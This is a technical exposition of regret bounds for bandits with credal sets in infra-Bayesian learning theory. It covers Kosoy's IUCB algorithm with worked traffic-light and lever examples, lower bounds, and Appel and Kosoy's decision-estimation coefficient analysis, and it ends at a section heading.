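Restarting a bandit algorithm is harmless because the agent faces the same problem in every round. When actions have lasting effects, restarting the algorithm doesn't undo them, and there are far fewer finite-time results for this setting.

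In the classical theory, the diameter bounds cover Markov decision processes without traps, but Leike and colleagues' theorem for general environments gives no rate. With a fixed discount factor, the theorem's recoverability condition can fail even when the agent can always get from any state to any other, as in the example of the agent with γ = 0.8 that prefers to stay where it is.

Kosoy's result about advisors gives a regret rate for a single lifetime, but only for finitely many hypotheses and with settings that depend on γ. The number of rounds before the agent draws a new hypothesis grows as (1 − γ)^(−1/4), and the probability below which it discards a hypothesis shrinks as (1 − γ)^(1/4). The proof does not cover an agent that uses the same settings for every γ.

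For laws with hidden states, the theorem about communicating classes is only asymptotic. Appel and Kosoy's finite-time bounds for laws with states are for the episodic setting. Treating an agent's whole life as one episode doesn't give a useful bound, because the agent then chooses a policy only once, and a regret bound for T = 1 is vacuous.

The agent could divide its lifetime into blocks of H rounds and treat each as an episode that may start in any state. The benchmark then falls to the value that the agent can guarantee from the worst starting state, which is a trap if one exists. If the agent can get from any state to any other in D rounds on average, however the environment behaves within the law, the benchmark falls by at most about D/H per round. Longer blocks reduce this loss but leave fewer blocks to learn from. This is only an outline, and a full proof would have to find the best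 block length and work out how the regret depends on D.

The doubling trick would then be a minor issue. Each restart might leave the agent in a bad state, but recovering would take about D rounds, and there are only about log₂ T restarts. With D = 100 and a million rounds, that adds about 2,000 to the regret. A good bound for a known T is still missing.

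## Bandits with unknown credal sets

A uniform regret bound for infinitely many arms and laws requires the laws to share some structure that lets the agent learn about some arms by pulling others. In a linear bandit, every arm's expected reward is a weighted sum with the same unknown weights. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* extends this idea to credal sets. An unknown vector fixes linear constraints on the outcomes of each arm, and the environment may do anything that satisfies them. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published a revised version of Kosoy's thesis in 2025. In *linear infra bayesian bandits*, the post that announced the thesis, she presents it as a complement to earlier regret bounds for infra-MDPs, which cover environments with states, while her bound scales with the number of unknown parameters.

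### A law for a city's traffic lights

Kosoy illustrates the setting with a simple city. Residents of A can drive to the beach at B or the cinema at C. A third road, from D to E, crosses the roads from A to B and from A to C, with traffic lights at both crossings. Each day the agent sets how long the light at each crossing is red and how long it is green for drivers from A. Drivers on DE have a green light whenever drivers from A have a red one. The agent then observes the number of trips on each road, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

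The class of laws has two unknown parameters, θ_DE and θ_A. The expected number of trips on DE is always θ_DE, and the expected numbers of trips to the beach and to the cinema always add up to θ_A. How residents split these trips between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights themselves, and the agent has no probabilities for it. The credal set therefore contains every outcome distribution that satisfies the two equations.

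The reward is minus the total waiting time. If a light is red for time r and green for time g, a driver arrives during red with probability r/(r + g) and then waits r/2 on average, so the expected wait is r²/(2(r + g)). The table gives the expected reward for three settings when θ_A = 0.8 and θ_DE = 0.6.

| Setting | Everyone goes to the beach | Everyone goes to the cinema | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
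| All durations 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Red light on AC cut to 0.5, the rest 1 | −0.55 | −0.42 | −0.55 |
| All durations 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

When all durations are equal, how the drivers split makes no difference. Cutting the red light on AC helps drivers going to the cinema, but drivers on DE then face a red light two thirds of the time at that crossing. If more than 0.5 of the 0.8 trips go to the beach, the change does more harm than good. An agent that knows the law but can't predict the split therefore prefers to leave the light unchanged.

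Halving every duration halves every wait, because the model has no queues and no time lost when the lights change. If durations may range from 0.5 to 1, making every light as short as possible gives the best guarantee under this law, but not under every law in the class. If θ_A = 0.2 and θ_DE = 0.8, keeping the light red for 1 and green for 0.5 on both roads from A guarantees −0.2, while the short lights guarantee only −0.225. The agent therefore has to learn θ_A and θ_DE.

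It can do this no matter how the drivers behave, because the total number of trips from A has the same expected value every day. After 400 days, the average total typically differs from θ_A by at most 0.05. The agent may never learn anything useful about the split, but it doesn't need to, because the maximin value doesn't depend on it.

### The linear setting

In general, a law in this setting consists of W equations for each arm. Appel and Kosoy write them as

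F(a, θ, μ) = 0

where a is the arm, μ is the outcome distribution and θ is the unknown vector. The agent knows the function F. For a fixed arm, F is linear in μ for any given θ and linear in θ for any given μ. The credal set of arm a contains every distribution μ that solves the equations. For the traffic lights, W is 2 and θ is the vector (1, θ_DE, θ_A), where the 1 takes care of constant terms.

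Constraints on conditional probabilities can also be written as linear equations. In another of Kosoy's examples, a doctor chooses the doses of several drugs each month and observes which of three symptoms the patient has. Earlier research gives the probability of symptom A for any doses, and the probability of symptom C for each combination of A and B, except for five numbers that differ between patients. Symptom B follows no known pattern. For example, requiring C to have probability 0.3 whenever B is present gives the linear equation P(B and C) − 0.3 × P(B) = 0.

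Outcomes can also be points in a convex set, such as the three trip numbers, and the equations then constrain only the expected outcome. Here Kosoy requires the reward to be a convex function of the outcome that doesn't change too quickly. Because the reward is convex, the average reward is never lower than the reward of the average outcome, so the agent can judge an arm by its average outcome.

The ordinary linear bandit is a special case in which the outcome is the reward and the only equation is that the expected reward equals θ · x, where x is the arm's feature vector. The arm's credal set then contains every reward distribution with this mean, so the environment may change the distribution from round to round as long as each arm's mean stays the same.

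### Why the reward is not enough feedback

If the agent sees only its reward, a linear equation either fixes the expected reward exactly or doesn't restrict it at all, so equations give no interesting credal sets in between. The obvious alternative is inequalities, such as "this arm has an expected reward of at least 0.4". Kosoy warns of poor regret bounds for classes defined by inequalities, and an example shows how bad they can be.

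Let the arms be all directions in d-dimensional space, and let θ be an unknown direction. Under the law, arm x gives a reward of 1 with probability at least θ · x, the cosine of the angle between x and θ. The maximin value is 1, which the agent gets by choosing x = θ. The environment can satisfy the law by giving a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 for every arm more than 60° away from θ, and with probability θ · x for the others.

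The agent now can't tell the distant arms apart, so it can only guess. With d = 200, fewer than one direction in a trillion lies within 60° of θ. If θ is random, the agent has less than a 0.02% chance of trying one of these directions in a billion rounds, and its regret is about 500 million. If the law instead fixed the expected reward at exactly θ · x, every arm would provide information about θ, and the d√T rate of ordinary linear bandits would give a regret of about 6 million.

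Kosoy therefore requires equations and lets the agent observe more than its reward. The extra information can sometimes come from the reward itself. If the reward r lies between −1 and 1, the agent can record the pair (r, r²). A law that fixes the expected value of r² at 0.25 is a linear equation, but it allows any expected reward from −0.5 to 0.5.

Partial monitoring models also give the learner a signal other than its reward. Kosoy and Pathak note that these models use a different benchmark, either the best action for the true environment or the best fixed action in hindsight.

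### The IUCB algorithm

Ordinary UCB is optimistic about arms that it has rarely tried. Kosoy's algorithm, imprecise UCB (IUCB), applies the same optimism to whole laws. It works in cycles and pulls only one arm in each cycle.

1. The agent keeps a confidence set of laws that its observations have not ruled out. At the start, this is the whole class.
2. It picks the law in the confidence set with the highest maximin value.
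3. It finds the arm that attains this value under that law, and pulls it round after round.
4. After each round, it averages the outcomes of the cycle so far and measures how far this average is from what the chosen law allows for the arm.
5. When the distance is too large to be due to chance, the cycle ends. The agent removes every law that the average clearly contradicts and returns to step 2.

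The agent has to repeat the arm because the environment may use a different distribution in every round. All these distributions lie in the true law's credal set for the arm, which is convex, so their average does too. The average outcome should therefore roughly satisfy the true law's equations, and the agent can use it to test any law. A single outcome is too noisy for this, and an average over different arms would mix outcomes that satisfy different equations.

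| Step | Ordinary UCB | IUCB |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | Average reward of each arm | Average outcome of one arm during a cycle |
| Confidence set | A range of expected rewards for each arm | A set of laws |
| Optimistic choice | Top of each arm's range | Law with the highest maximin value |
| Arm | Arm with the highest top | Arm that attains this maximin value |
| Next choice | After every round | After the average contradicts the chosen law |

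The true law remains in the confidence set with high probability, so the chosen law's maximin value V is at least as high as the true law's. If the average outcome during a cycle stays close to what the chosen law allows, the average reward is close to V or above it, and the agent has little or no regret. Otherwise, the agent has evidence against the chosen law and can remove it. The environment can therefore prevent the agent from learning only by producing outcomes that give it an average reward close to V or higher.

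In the traffic light example with true values θ_A = 0.8 and θ_DE = 0.6, the agent first picks the law with no traffic, because nobody waits under it. A few days of traffic refute this law. Suppose the remaining laws have values of θ_A and θ_DE within 0.2 of the true ones. The most optimistic has θ_A = 0.6 and θ_DE = 0.4, and its best setting makes all the lights as short as possible. The law predicts a reward of −0.175 and the agent gets −0.25, but this setting is also the best one for the true law. Later cycles improve the prediction without changing the lights.

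This case is unusually easy because the equations are the same for every setting of the lights, so the agent learns equally fast whatever it does. In general the equations depend on the arm, as in the linear bandit, and the agent needs optimism to try arms that could be good.

### The main upper bound

The main theorem (Theorem 2 in the journal version) shows that IUCB's infra-regret grows no faster than √T, up to logarithmic factors, whichever law in the class is true. The constant in front depends on the dimensions of the problem and on two numbers, R and S. For finitely many outcomes, Appel and Kosoy give the bound as

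Z² × (1/S + 1) × R × √(WT)

up to constants and logarithms. Neither the number of arms nor the number of outcomes appears in it.

**The dimensions Z and W.** Z is the length of the vector θ, and W is the number of equations for each arm. With more equations, the average outcome has more ways to differ from its expected value by chance, so the agent has to tolerate larger deviations. Z determines how many cycles there can be. Each cycle ends only when the evidence against the chosen law exceeds the confidence set's threshold by a factor that grows with Z. Removing the contradicted laws then shrinks the volume of the confidence set by at least a constant factor, so the number of cycles is roughly proportional to Z times a logarithm. Because Z affects both the number of cycles and the regret in each one, the bound grows faster than Z.

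**The sine S.** The solutions of a law's equations form a flat surface, such as a line or a plane, and only the part of it inside the set of possible outcomes is allowed. In two dimensions, this could be a line that crosses the edge of a triangle, and S is then the sine of the smallest angle at which such a line meets an edge. More generally, as Kosoy and Pathak state the condition, any solution p outside the set of possible outcomes must satisfy

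distance from p to the possible outcomes ≥ S × distance from p to the allowed outcomes

The bound depends on S because an average outcome can be close to the surface but far from its allowed part. Suppose the average outcome is at distance δ from the nearest point p on the surface. The average is a possible outcome, so p is at most δ from the set of possible outcomes and at most δ/S from an allowed one. The average outcome is then at most δ + δ/S from an allowed outcome, hence the factor 1/S + 1. An angle of 30° gives S = 0.5 and a factor of 3, and an angle of 1° gives a factor of about 58. For the traffic lights, S is about 0.71 in ordinary distance, because the line of possible splits meets the limits on trips at 45°.

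The condition number R measures how unevenly the equations react to changes in the outcome, for different laws and arms. If the coefficients in an arm's equations are nearly zero, a tiny change in θ can completely change the outcomes that the law allows for that arm. The agent may then know θ precisely and still not know what the arm does. For the traffic lights, R is small because θ changes only the constant terms.

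If we set R to 1 and ignore constants and logarithms, the formula for finitely many outcomes gives a regret bound of about 31√T in the traffic example with Z = 3 and W = 2. The bound on average loss then falls below 0.1 after roughly 94,000 days, or 258 years, whereas an agent that averaged the traffic counts would find a good setting within months. The theorem covers every problem of this form, including ones where learning is much harder, and doesn't use the features that make this one easy.

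An expected regret bound allows rare runs with very high losses. The journal version therefore also defines a δ-regret, the smallest number that the shortfall exceeds with probability at most δ in every consistent environment.

### Why the bound needs the dimension, S and R

Kosoy's thesis also proves lower bounds for special cases, which show that regret must depend on the dimension, on S and on R. For the dimension, an environment consistent with the law may behave exactly like an ordinary linear bandit, so the agent can't beat the classical rate, which is d√T for some sets of arms.

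When S is small, linear equations can act as inequalities. In the earlier example, where the arms are directions in 200 dimensions, we can add a third outcome, a signal with no reward. The new law requires the signal's probability to be s times the amount by which the probability of reward exceeds θ · x. This equation is linear, but because the signal's probability can't be negative, the probability of reward must still be at least θ · x.

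If s is 0.3, the signal is common enough for the agent to learn where θ lies. But if s is 10⁻¹², the agent has at most a 0.15% chance of seeing the signal even once in a billion rounds. Without it, the agent can only guess, and it loses about half its reward. The equation's surface meets the edge where the signal has probability zero at an angle of about s, so S is also tiny. Any correct regret bound for this class must therefore become very large as S approaches zero.

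An example with a single unknown number shows the role of R. Let the arms be the numbers between 0 and 1, and let arm x have the expected reward

ε² / (ε² + (x − θ)²)

This is a spike of width ε around the unknown number θ. Multiplying by the denominator gives an equation linear in the vector (1, θ, θ²), so Z = 3 and W = 1. The credal sets restrict the expected reward to a single value between 0 and 1, so S causes no difficulty. With ε = 10⁻⁶ and θ chosen at random, each pull before the first reward has about a three in a million chance of giving one. Over 100,000 rounds, the agent has at most a 32% chance of getting any reward, so it loses at least about two thirds of the reward it could have collected.

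Without R, the regret bound would be about 5,700 here, ignoring constants and logarithms, but the actual regret is at least 68,000. The coefficient of the expected reward in the equation ranges from 10⁻¹² at x = θ to about 1 for distant arms. This makes R so large that the bound with R is not useful.

### Logarithmic regret and zero-sum games

Kosoy's thesis also has a logarithmic bound, like the one for ordinary bandits, for problems with a positive gap between the best arm and the others. It has consequences for zero-sum games.

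A gap between the best arm and the others limits how long a cycle on a wrong arm can last. After t rounds of a cycle, the agent's average shortfall from the true maximin value is at most about c/√t, where c depends on the dimensions, S and R. If every arm except the best falls short by at least g per round, a cycle on a wrong arm lasts at most (c/g)² rounds and adds at most c²/g to the regret. The number of cycles grows logarithmically with T, so the total regret also grows logarithmically, up to further logarithmic factors.

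Regret can be of order √T even when the arms' guaranteed values differ. Suppose one arm always has mean reward 0.5, while the other's mean can take any value in [0, 1], so its guaranteed value is 0 and the gap is 0.5. The second arm's actual mean could be 0.5 − δ. If the class also contains laws under which this arm always has mean 0.5 + δ, the agent needs about 1/δ² pulls to rule them out and loses δ on each, for a total of about 1/δ. With δ around 1/√T, the regret is of order √T for any agent that has a √T bound on the whole class.

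In a zero-sum game, the agent can avoid this problem by observing what its opponent does. Suppose the agent picks a row, the opponent picks a column, and the matrix gives the agent's probability of winning:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 |

An agent that sees only wins and losses is in the position just described, because an opponent who plays column 1 slightly more than half the time makes row 2 win slightly less than half the time. If the agent also sees the columns, it soon notices that row 2 never wins against column 1 and therefore guarantees nothing. This is a law in Kosoy's sense. The outcome is the column together with the result, and for each row and column, the probability of seeing that column and winning equals the matrix entry times the probability of the column.

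For games with few rows, there are better bounds than IUCB's. A game with ten rows and ten columns has at least 100 unknown entries, so the factor Z² is at least 10,000. Exp3, the standard algorithm for adversarial bandits, ignores the columns and has regret of order √(KT ln K) with K rows, which is about 5√T here. *Matrix games with bandit feedback* (O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband, 2020) proves regret bounds for versions of UCB in such games that hold against any opponent. These algorithms do much better than Exp3 in experiments, but according to Kosoy, their proven bounds are no better than Exp3's. The paper also shows that Thompson sampling, which is nearly optimal for ordinary bandits, fails catastrophically in these games.

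Later results on logarithmic regret differ in their benchmark. *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) measures regret against the best payoff that a single row (a pure strategy) can guarantee, and proves logarithmic bounds with a constant that depends on the game. One of its algorithms needs to see the opponent's actions and another doesn't. The results extend to games with large action sets where the payoff is linear in each player's action.

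The Nash regret uses a higher benchmark, the value the agent can guarantee by randomizing over rows. In the game with 2/3 and 1/3 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, either row alone guarantees 0, but playing the first row a third of the time guarantees 2/9. *On the Limitations and Possibilities of Nash Regret Minimization* (2023) tested algorithms on this game against three kinds of opponent, for up to 100 million rounds. The regret of UCB and Exp3 grew roughly as √T, while the regret of the new algorithm kept slowing in a way consistent with growth as a power of ln T.

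At the time, a proof for this kind of feedback existed only for 2×2 games. *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) extends it to all finite matrix games in which the agent sees the opponent's actions. These results are much sharper than a √T bound, but they rely on a finite matrix. Kosoy's bound also covers infinitely many arms and unknown parameters shared between arms.

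### From Z² to Z

Appel and Kosoy reduced the dependence on the dimension of the hypothesis space in 2025. For finite but possibly very large sets of arms and outcomes, they prove a regret bound of

Z × (1/S + 1) × R × √(WT)

again up to constants and logarithms. They get it by bounding the class's decision-estimation coefficient, which measures how much regret an agent must pay for information, instead of analysing IUCB.

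The new bound matches the classical linear bandit rate in its dependence on the dimension. An ordinary linear bandit has one equation per arm and S = 1, so the new bound grows as d√T, while the old one grew as d²√T. Allowing for distributions that change within credal sets therefore doesn't make the bound grow faster with the dimension than in an ordinary linear bandit, but the bound is larger when S is small or R is large.

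The difference matters most for large problems. The number of rounds needed to reach a given average loss grows as the square of the factor in front of √T, so its dependence on Z falls from Z⁴ to Z². With Z = 10, one equation, S = 1 and R = 1, the old bound falls below an average loss of 0.1 after 4 million rounds and the new one after 40,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. In the traffic example, the wait falls from 258 years to about 29.

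### Computing time

These bounds don't limit the time the agent needs to choose an arm. IUCB has to find the law with the highest maximin value in a confidence set that can have a complicated shape, and Appel and Kosoy leave the efficiency of their algorithm open. Kosoy and Pathak found a special case solvable in polynomial time with regret of order √T, up to logarithms. In this case, the set of arms and the set of outcomes are both balls, and the reward is a linear function of the arm plus a linear function of the outcome. The traffic example meets neither condition, since the trip counts lie in a cube and each trip's cost depends on the lights.

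The paper first describes a simpler learner. IUCB starts with all laws and removes those it can refute, whereas this learner starts with a very small ellipsoid of combinations of arms and expected outcomes that it considers possible, and enlarges it when what happens doesn't fit. A smaller set of possible outcomes has a better worst case, so this learner is also optimistic.

The learner pulls the same arm for n rounds and checks whether the average outcome fits the ellipsoid. If it doesn't, the learner enlarges the ellipsoid. Each enlargement increases the volume by a constant factor, so there can be only about log n such surprises, and each wastes at most n rounds. In the remaining rounds, the learner loses about 1/√n per round because of noise in the averages. Ignoring log factors, the total regret is about n + T/√n, which grows as T^(2/3) when n = T^(2/3). For a million rounds, this is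 of order 10,000, compared with 1,000 for the √T rate that the final algorithm reaches.

The special case seems close to the limit of what can be computed efficiently. Kosoy and Pathak show that several small generalizations are NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve them unless P = NP. In the broader linear setting, an agent can therefore have enough data to learn a law and still be unable to compute how to act on it in a reasonable time.

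## How hard a class of laws is to learn

IUCB solves one family of problems, and its proof relies on that family's linear equations. Appel and Kosoy wanted a theory for any class of laws. They measure how hard a class is to learn by its decision-estimation coefficient (DEC), an idea they took from a theory of ordinary models, in which each action has a single outcome distribution. The agent can learn the class if the DEC shrinks fast enough as the agent looks for finer differences between laws. Appel and Kosoy also used the DEC to improve the bound for linear bandits.

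### Earning well or telling hypotheses apart

*The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (Foster, Kakade and colleagues, 2021) introduced the decision-estimation coefficient (DEC). Suppose an agent has an estimate of the outcome distribution of each action and a list of hypotheses that might be true instead. If some of these hypotheses were true, the outcomes would soon differ visibly from the estimate. Under the rest, the agent can't count on new evidence, so its actions should already earn nearly as much as possible. The DEC is the loss per round that remains when the agent balances gathering evidence and earning reward as well as it can. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), the DEC also gives a lower bound on the regret of every algorithm and determines how much an algorithm should explore.

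The squared Hellinger distance measures how easily outcomes distinguish two distributions:

D²(μ, ν) = 1 − sum over outcomes o of √(μ(o) × ν(o))

The squared Hellinger distance D² is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. Foster and colleagues leave out a factor of ½, so their values are twice as large. Telling two distributions apart takes about 1/D² samples. For a lever that pays with probability 0.3 or 0.7, D² is about 0.083, so about 12 pulls are enough. For probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, D² is about 0.005, so it takes about 200 pulls.

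The simplest version of the DEC comes from Foster, Golowich and Han (2023), in *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient*. Let M̂ be the estimate, p a distribution over actions, f_M(a) the expected reward of action a under hypothesis M, and v(M) the highest expected reward under M. The constrained DEC is

min over p of max over M of [v(M) − average of f_M(a)]

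where a follows p, and the maximum covers only hypotheses for which the average of D²(M̂(a), M(a)) is at most ε². The number ε is a tolerance. Hypotheses within it look too much like the estimate for the agent to rule them out soon.

For example, suppose a steady lever pays with probability 0.5. An unknown lever pays with probability 0.3 under hypothesis A and 0.7 under hypothesis B, and the agent's estimate agrees with A. Let p be the probability that the agent pulls the unknown lever. With ε = 0.1, B is within the tolerance when 0.083p ≤ 0.01, which means p is at most 0.12. The agent would then lose at least 0.176 a round if B were true. If p is slightly above 0.12, only A is within the tolerance, and under A the agent loses about 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.024 a round. The constrained DEC is therefore about 0.024.

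For any small ε, the same calculation gives about 2.4ε². If ε² = 1/T, the total over T rounds is about 2.4, the same loss as 12 pulls of a bad lever.

The DEC of a class is the largest value over all estimates, including mixtures of hypotheses that don't belong to the class. Foster, Golowich and Han proved that the regret does depend on these mixtures. For K ordinary arms, the DEC is of order ε√K, and setting ε to 1/√T gives the usual regret rate of √(KT).

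The DEC can also stay large, as in the earlier example where exactly one lever always pays and the others never do. Suppose there are N levers and, under the estimate, none of them pays. Whatever the agent does, there is at least one lever that it pulls with probability 1/N or less. If ε² is at least 1/N, the hypothesis that this lever pays is within the tolerance, and under that hypothesis the agent misses almost all of the reward. The DEC is therefore close to 1 until the horizon is about N, and with infinitely many levers it never falls.

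### A distance from one credal set to another

Appel and Kosoy change the definition in three ways so that it works for laws. They first replace the Hellinger distance between two distributions with a one-sided distance from a credal set Ψ to a credal set Φ:

D(Ψ → Φ) = max over μ in Ψ of [min over ν in Φ of D(μ, ν)]

This distance is zero when Ψ lies inside Φ. Every distribution in Ψ could then have come from an environment consistent with Φ, so no outcome predicted by Ψ is evidence against Φ.

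If a lever's estimated payout rate is 0.6, the estimate's distance to a law that allows rates from 0.5 to 0.7 is zero. Its squared Hellinger distance to a law that allows rates from 0.1 to 0.3 is about 0.047, measured to the nearest allowed rate, 0.3.

A symmetric distance would make the agent expect to rule out wide laws too easily. For example, a law that allows every rate also allows 0, and the squared distance from 0 to the estimate of 0.6 is about 0.37. If this counted as a difference, the agent would expect a few pulls to rule out a law that is true of every environment.

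### Regret against the estimate

In the ordinary DEC, the loss under hypothesis M is v(M) − f_M(a). For a law, f_M(a) is the worst-case expected reward of a, which may be far below the reward the agent actually gets.

Under the earlier law, the left lever pays at a rate of 0.5 to 0.7 and the right lever at 0.2 to 0.9, so the maximin value is 0.5. Suppose the right lever currently pays at 0.85 and the agent has estimated this correctly. The ordinary formula gives a loss of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 for pulling the right lever, although the agent earns 0.35 more than the law guarantees.

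Infra-regret compares the maximin value with the reward in the true environment. The agent doesn't know that environment, so Appel and Kosoy use the estimate M̂ instead, and the loss becomes v(M) − f_M̂(a). In the example, this is 0.5 − 0.85 = −0.35.

The change makes little difference in ordinary bandits, because hypotheses close to the estimate predict nearly the same reward. With laws, the change makes the agent depend on the estimate not being too optimistic about reward, so the regret bound needs a separate term for this.

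### A soft cutoff

The constrained DEC excludes every hypothesis outside the tolerance, even one just outside it. Estimators guarantee only that their total error over all rounds is small, so the true hypothesis may be outside the tolerance in some rounds. In those rounds, the constrained DEC does not bound the loss. Foster, Golowich and Han call this false exclusion.

For an agent that only has to name a good action at the end, they solve the problem by testing several estimates. The estimate is accurate enough in at least half of the exploration rounds, so the agent picks a few exploration rounds at random, collects more data, and keeps the action distribution from the round whose estimate fits the new data best. Their algorithm for minimizing regret is more complicated. Appel and Kosoy report that it did not generalize well to laws, mainly because they could not prove a regret guarantee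 for laws too far from the estimate.

They use a gradual cutoff instead. Let w assign each law a weight of 0 or more, with a total of at most 1. The fuzzy DEC is

min over p of max over w of [sum over laws M of w(M) × (v(M) − average of f_M̂(a))]

where w must satisfy

sum over laws M of w(M) × average of D²(M̂(a) → M(a)) ≤ ε²

A law at a squared distance of ε² or less can have a weight of 1. A law at 2ε² can have a weight of at most ½, so at most half of the loss under it counts. If the fuzzy DEC is d, the loss under a law at squared distance x is at most d × max(1, x/ε²). For example, with d = 0.05 and ε² = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.05 at squared distance 0.01 and at most 0.2 at squared distance 0.04. At squared distance 0.2, the limit reaches 1 and is no longer informative.

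The soft cutoff can make a class look harder to learn than it is. In the example with hypotheses A and B, with weight w on B and 1 − w on A, the weighted loss is 0.2p + 0.2w and the condition is 0.083pw ≤ ε². The agent does best by pulling the unknown lever with probability p = 3.46ε, which gives a fuzzy DEC of about 1.38ε. At ε = 0.1 this is 0.138, compared with 0.024 for the constrained DEC. If we again set ε to 1/√T, the total loss appears to grow as √T, although a fixed number of pulls is enough to tell the two hypotheses apart.

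### A price for information

The 2021 paper by Foster and colleagues used another form, the offset DEC, which has no cutoff and instead subtracts a reward for information. Appel and Kosoy's version for laws is

dec_γ = min over p of max over M of [v(M) − average of f_M̂(a) − γ × average of D²(M̂(a) → M(a))]

γ (unrelated to the discount factor) is the amount of reward the agent is willing to lose per unit of squared distance. For K ordinary arms, the offset DEC is about K/γ. The regret bound is then of order T × K/γ + γ × Est, where Est is the estimator's total error. Choosing γ to minimize this expression gives 2√(KT × Est).

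The fuzzy DEC equals the offset DEC at the best price, provided the class is compact (roughly, it contains the limits of its own sequences of laws):

fuzzy DEC at ε = min over γ of [max(dec_γ, 0) + γε²]

In the lever example, dec_γ is about 0.479/γ for large enough γ. At ε = 0.1, the sum is smallest when γ is about 6.9. Both terms are then 0.069, and the total is 0.138, as before.

The equality holds for the fuzzy DEC because the weighted loss is linear in the weights w, so a general minimax theorem allows the minimum over γ and the maximum over w to be swapped. The maximum with 0 appears because, for a fixed γ, the worst weighting puts either all the weight on one law or no weight on any law. For the constrained DEC, the right-hand side is only an upper bound.

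Appel and Kosoy also show that allowing imprecise estimates doesn't make the problem harder. If we replace each credal set in an estimate with the distribution in it that has the lowest expected reward, the loss stays the same. The estimate can only get closer to the laws, so the set of laws that are hard to distinguish from it can only grow, and so can the fuzzy DEC. An estimator may therefore predict a single distribution for each action, even when the laws assign sets of distributions.

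### Estimations-to-Decisions

The DEC also defines an algorithm, Estimations-to-Decisions (E2D), which Foster and colleagues designed for ordinary models. Appel and Kosoy's version for laws needs to know the horizon T, a failure probability δ, and the estimator's inaccuracy bound β. The bound means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared distances from the estimates to any true law add up to at most β over all T rounds. Each round has four steps:

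1. The estimator uses the history to predict an outcome distribution for every action.
2. The agent finds the distribution p over actions that attains the minimum in the fuzzy DEC, using this estimate, the laws still in play and ε² = β/T.
3. It draws an action from p and observes the outcome.
4. For each law, it adds the average squared distance from the estimate to the law, under p, to a running total. If the total exceeds β, the agent drops the law.

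Outcomes count against a law only by changing the estimates. The agent drops a law when the estimates have been too far from it for too long. It keeps a true law with probability at least 1 − δ.

In the lever example, suppose that A is true, T is 10,000 and β is 10, and that the estimator always predicts the correct rates. Then ε² is 0.001, and the agent pulls the unknown lever about 11% of the time. Each round adds about 0.0091 to the total for hypothesis B, so the agent drops B after about 1,100 rounds. After that it always pulls the steady lever, and its total loss is about 24.

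### The upper bound

Theorem 1 of Appel and Kosoy limits the infra-regret of E2D under every law M in the class:

infra-regret(E2D, M, T) ≤ 2T × dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T)

Here dec(ε) is the largest fuzzy DEC over all estimates, and α is the estimator's optimism bound, which limits the total amount by which it overestimates reward. The proof splits the shortfall in each round into two parts:

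v(M) − true expected reward = (v(M) − estimated reward) + (estimated reward − true expected reward)

**The DEC term.** The fuzzy DEC measures a loss, the difference between the maximin value and the estimated reward. If the squared distance from the estimate to M in a round is x, the loss in that round is at most dec(ε) × (1 + x/ε²). Over T rounds, the squared distances add up to at most β, and β/ε² equals T, so the total loss is at most 2T × dec(ε). A hard cutoff would give no bound on the loss in rounds where the estimate is far from the true law.

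The optimism term measures how much more reward the agent expects than it gets. Suppose the true law allows a lever to pay at any rate of 0.7 or more. The lever actually pays at 0.8, but the estimator keeps predicting 0.9. That estimate is consistent with the law, so its distance to the law is zero. But the agent expects 0.1 more per round than it gets, or 1,000 over 10,000 rounds. With precise hypotheses this can't happen, because an estimate that matches the true distribution also has the right expected reward. Appel and Kosoy warn that an estimator that just averages past outcomes may have an optimism error proportional to the number of rounds T, so they construct a more careful one whose error is of order √T.

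The inaccuracy bound and the optimism bound each fail with probability at most δ. If either fails, the agent might lose the full reward in every round, so these failures add at most 2Tδ to the regret, which is 2 when δ = 1/T.

The bound can be far above the actual regret. In the lever example, the DEC term alone is at least 875, while the actual loss is about 24. The theorem does not use the fact that the agent soon drops B.

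The theorem gives better results for linear bandits with credal sets. Appel and Kosoy prove that their fuzzy DEC is at most

16 × (1/S + 1) × R × √(WZ) × ε × ln(1/ε)

and that the inaccuracy β is of order Z, up to logarithms. This makes ε about √(Z/T). The DEC and the estimator each contribute a factor of √Z, and their product is the single factor of Z in the improved bound. The theorem also holds for other measures of mismatch in place of the one-sided Hellinger distance, which Appel and Kosoy use for infra-MDPs.

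### The lower bound

To show that a large DEC makes regret unavoidable, Appel and Kosoy construct environments that a policy can't tell apart. They take the estimate M̂ for which the DEC is largest, let the policy interact with an environment that follows M̂ exactly, and record how often it takes each action. By the definition of the DEC, there is a weighting of laws, all hard to distinguish from M̂, under which these action frequencies lead to a large average loss.

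Each of these laws is consistent with the environment that always uses the allowed distribution closest to M̂. The outcomes of this environment look so much like those of M̂ that the policy behaves almost as it does under M̂, and therefore loses an amount close to the DEC in every round.

The policy may still detect a small difference and change its behaviour. In the proof, this can reduce the loss by up to about 14 × √(T ln T) × ε per round. At ε = 1/√T, this reduction is more than the largest possible reward, so the argument proves nothing. The argument works only if ε is so small that the DEC is larger than this reduction.

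The exact statement is Proposition 3. Suppose that, for some p between 0 and 1, the ratio of the fuzzy DEC to ε^p grows without limit as ε shrinks. Then, for large T, every policy has infra-regret of at least order T × dec(ε′) under some law in the class, where

ε′ = (1/√(T ln T))^(1/(1 − p))

For p = ½, the tolerance is about 1/(T ln T), instead of the 1/√T of the classical theory. At T = 10,000, ignoring the logarithm, it is 0.0001 instead of 0.01.

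The classical proofs can use a larger tolerance because no action has negative regret in an ordinary model. In one of them, Foster, Golowich and Han show that a policy takes bad actions with probability at least 1/4 under the estimate. This probability differs by at most 1/10 in the true environment, so the policy still takes bad actions with probability at least 0.15, and its other actions can't make up for the loss. Under a law, an action may earn more than the maximin value, so gains on some actions could offset losses on others, and this step doesn't carry over directly.

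Appel and Kosoy's environments also use the same distribution every time the agent takes a given action, so the lower bound does not use the environment's freedom to change its behaviour over time or react to the agent. An argument that used this freedom might give a higher bound.

### Which classes have power-law regret

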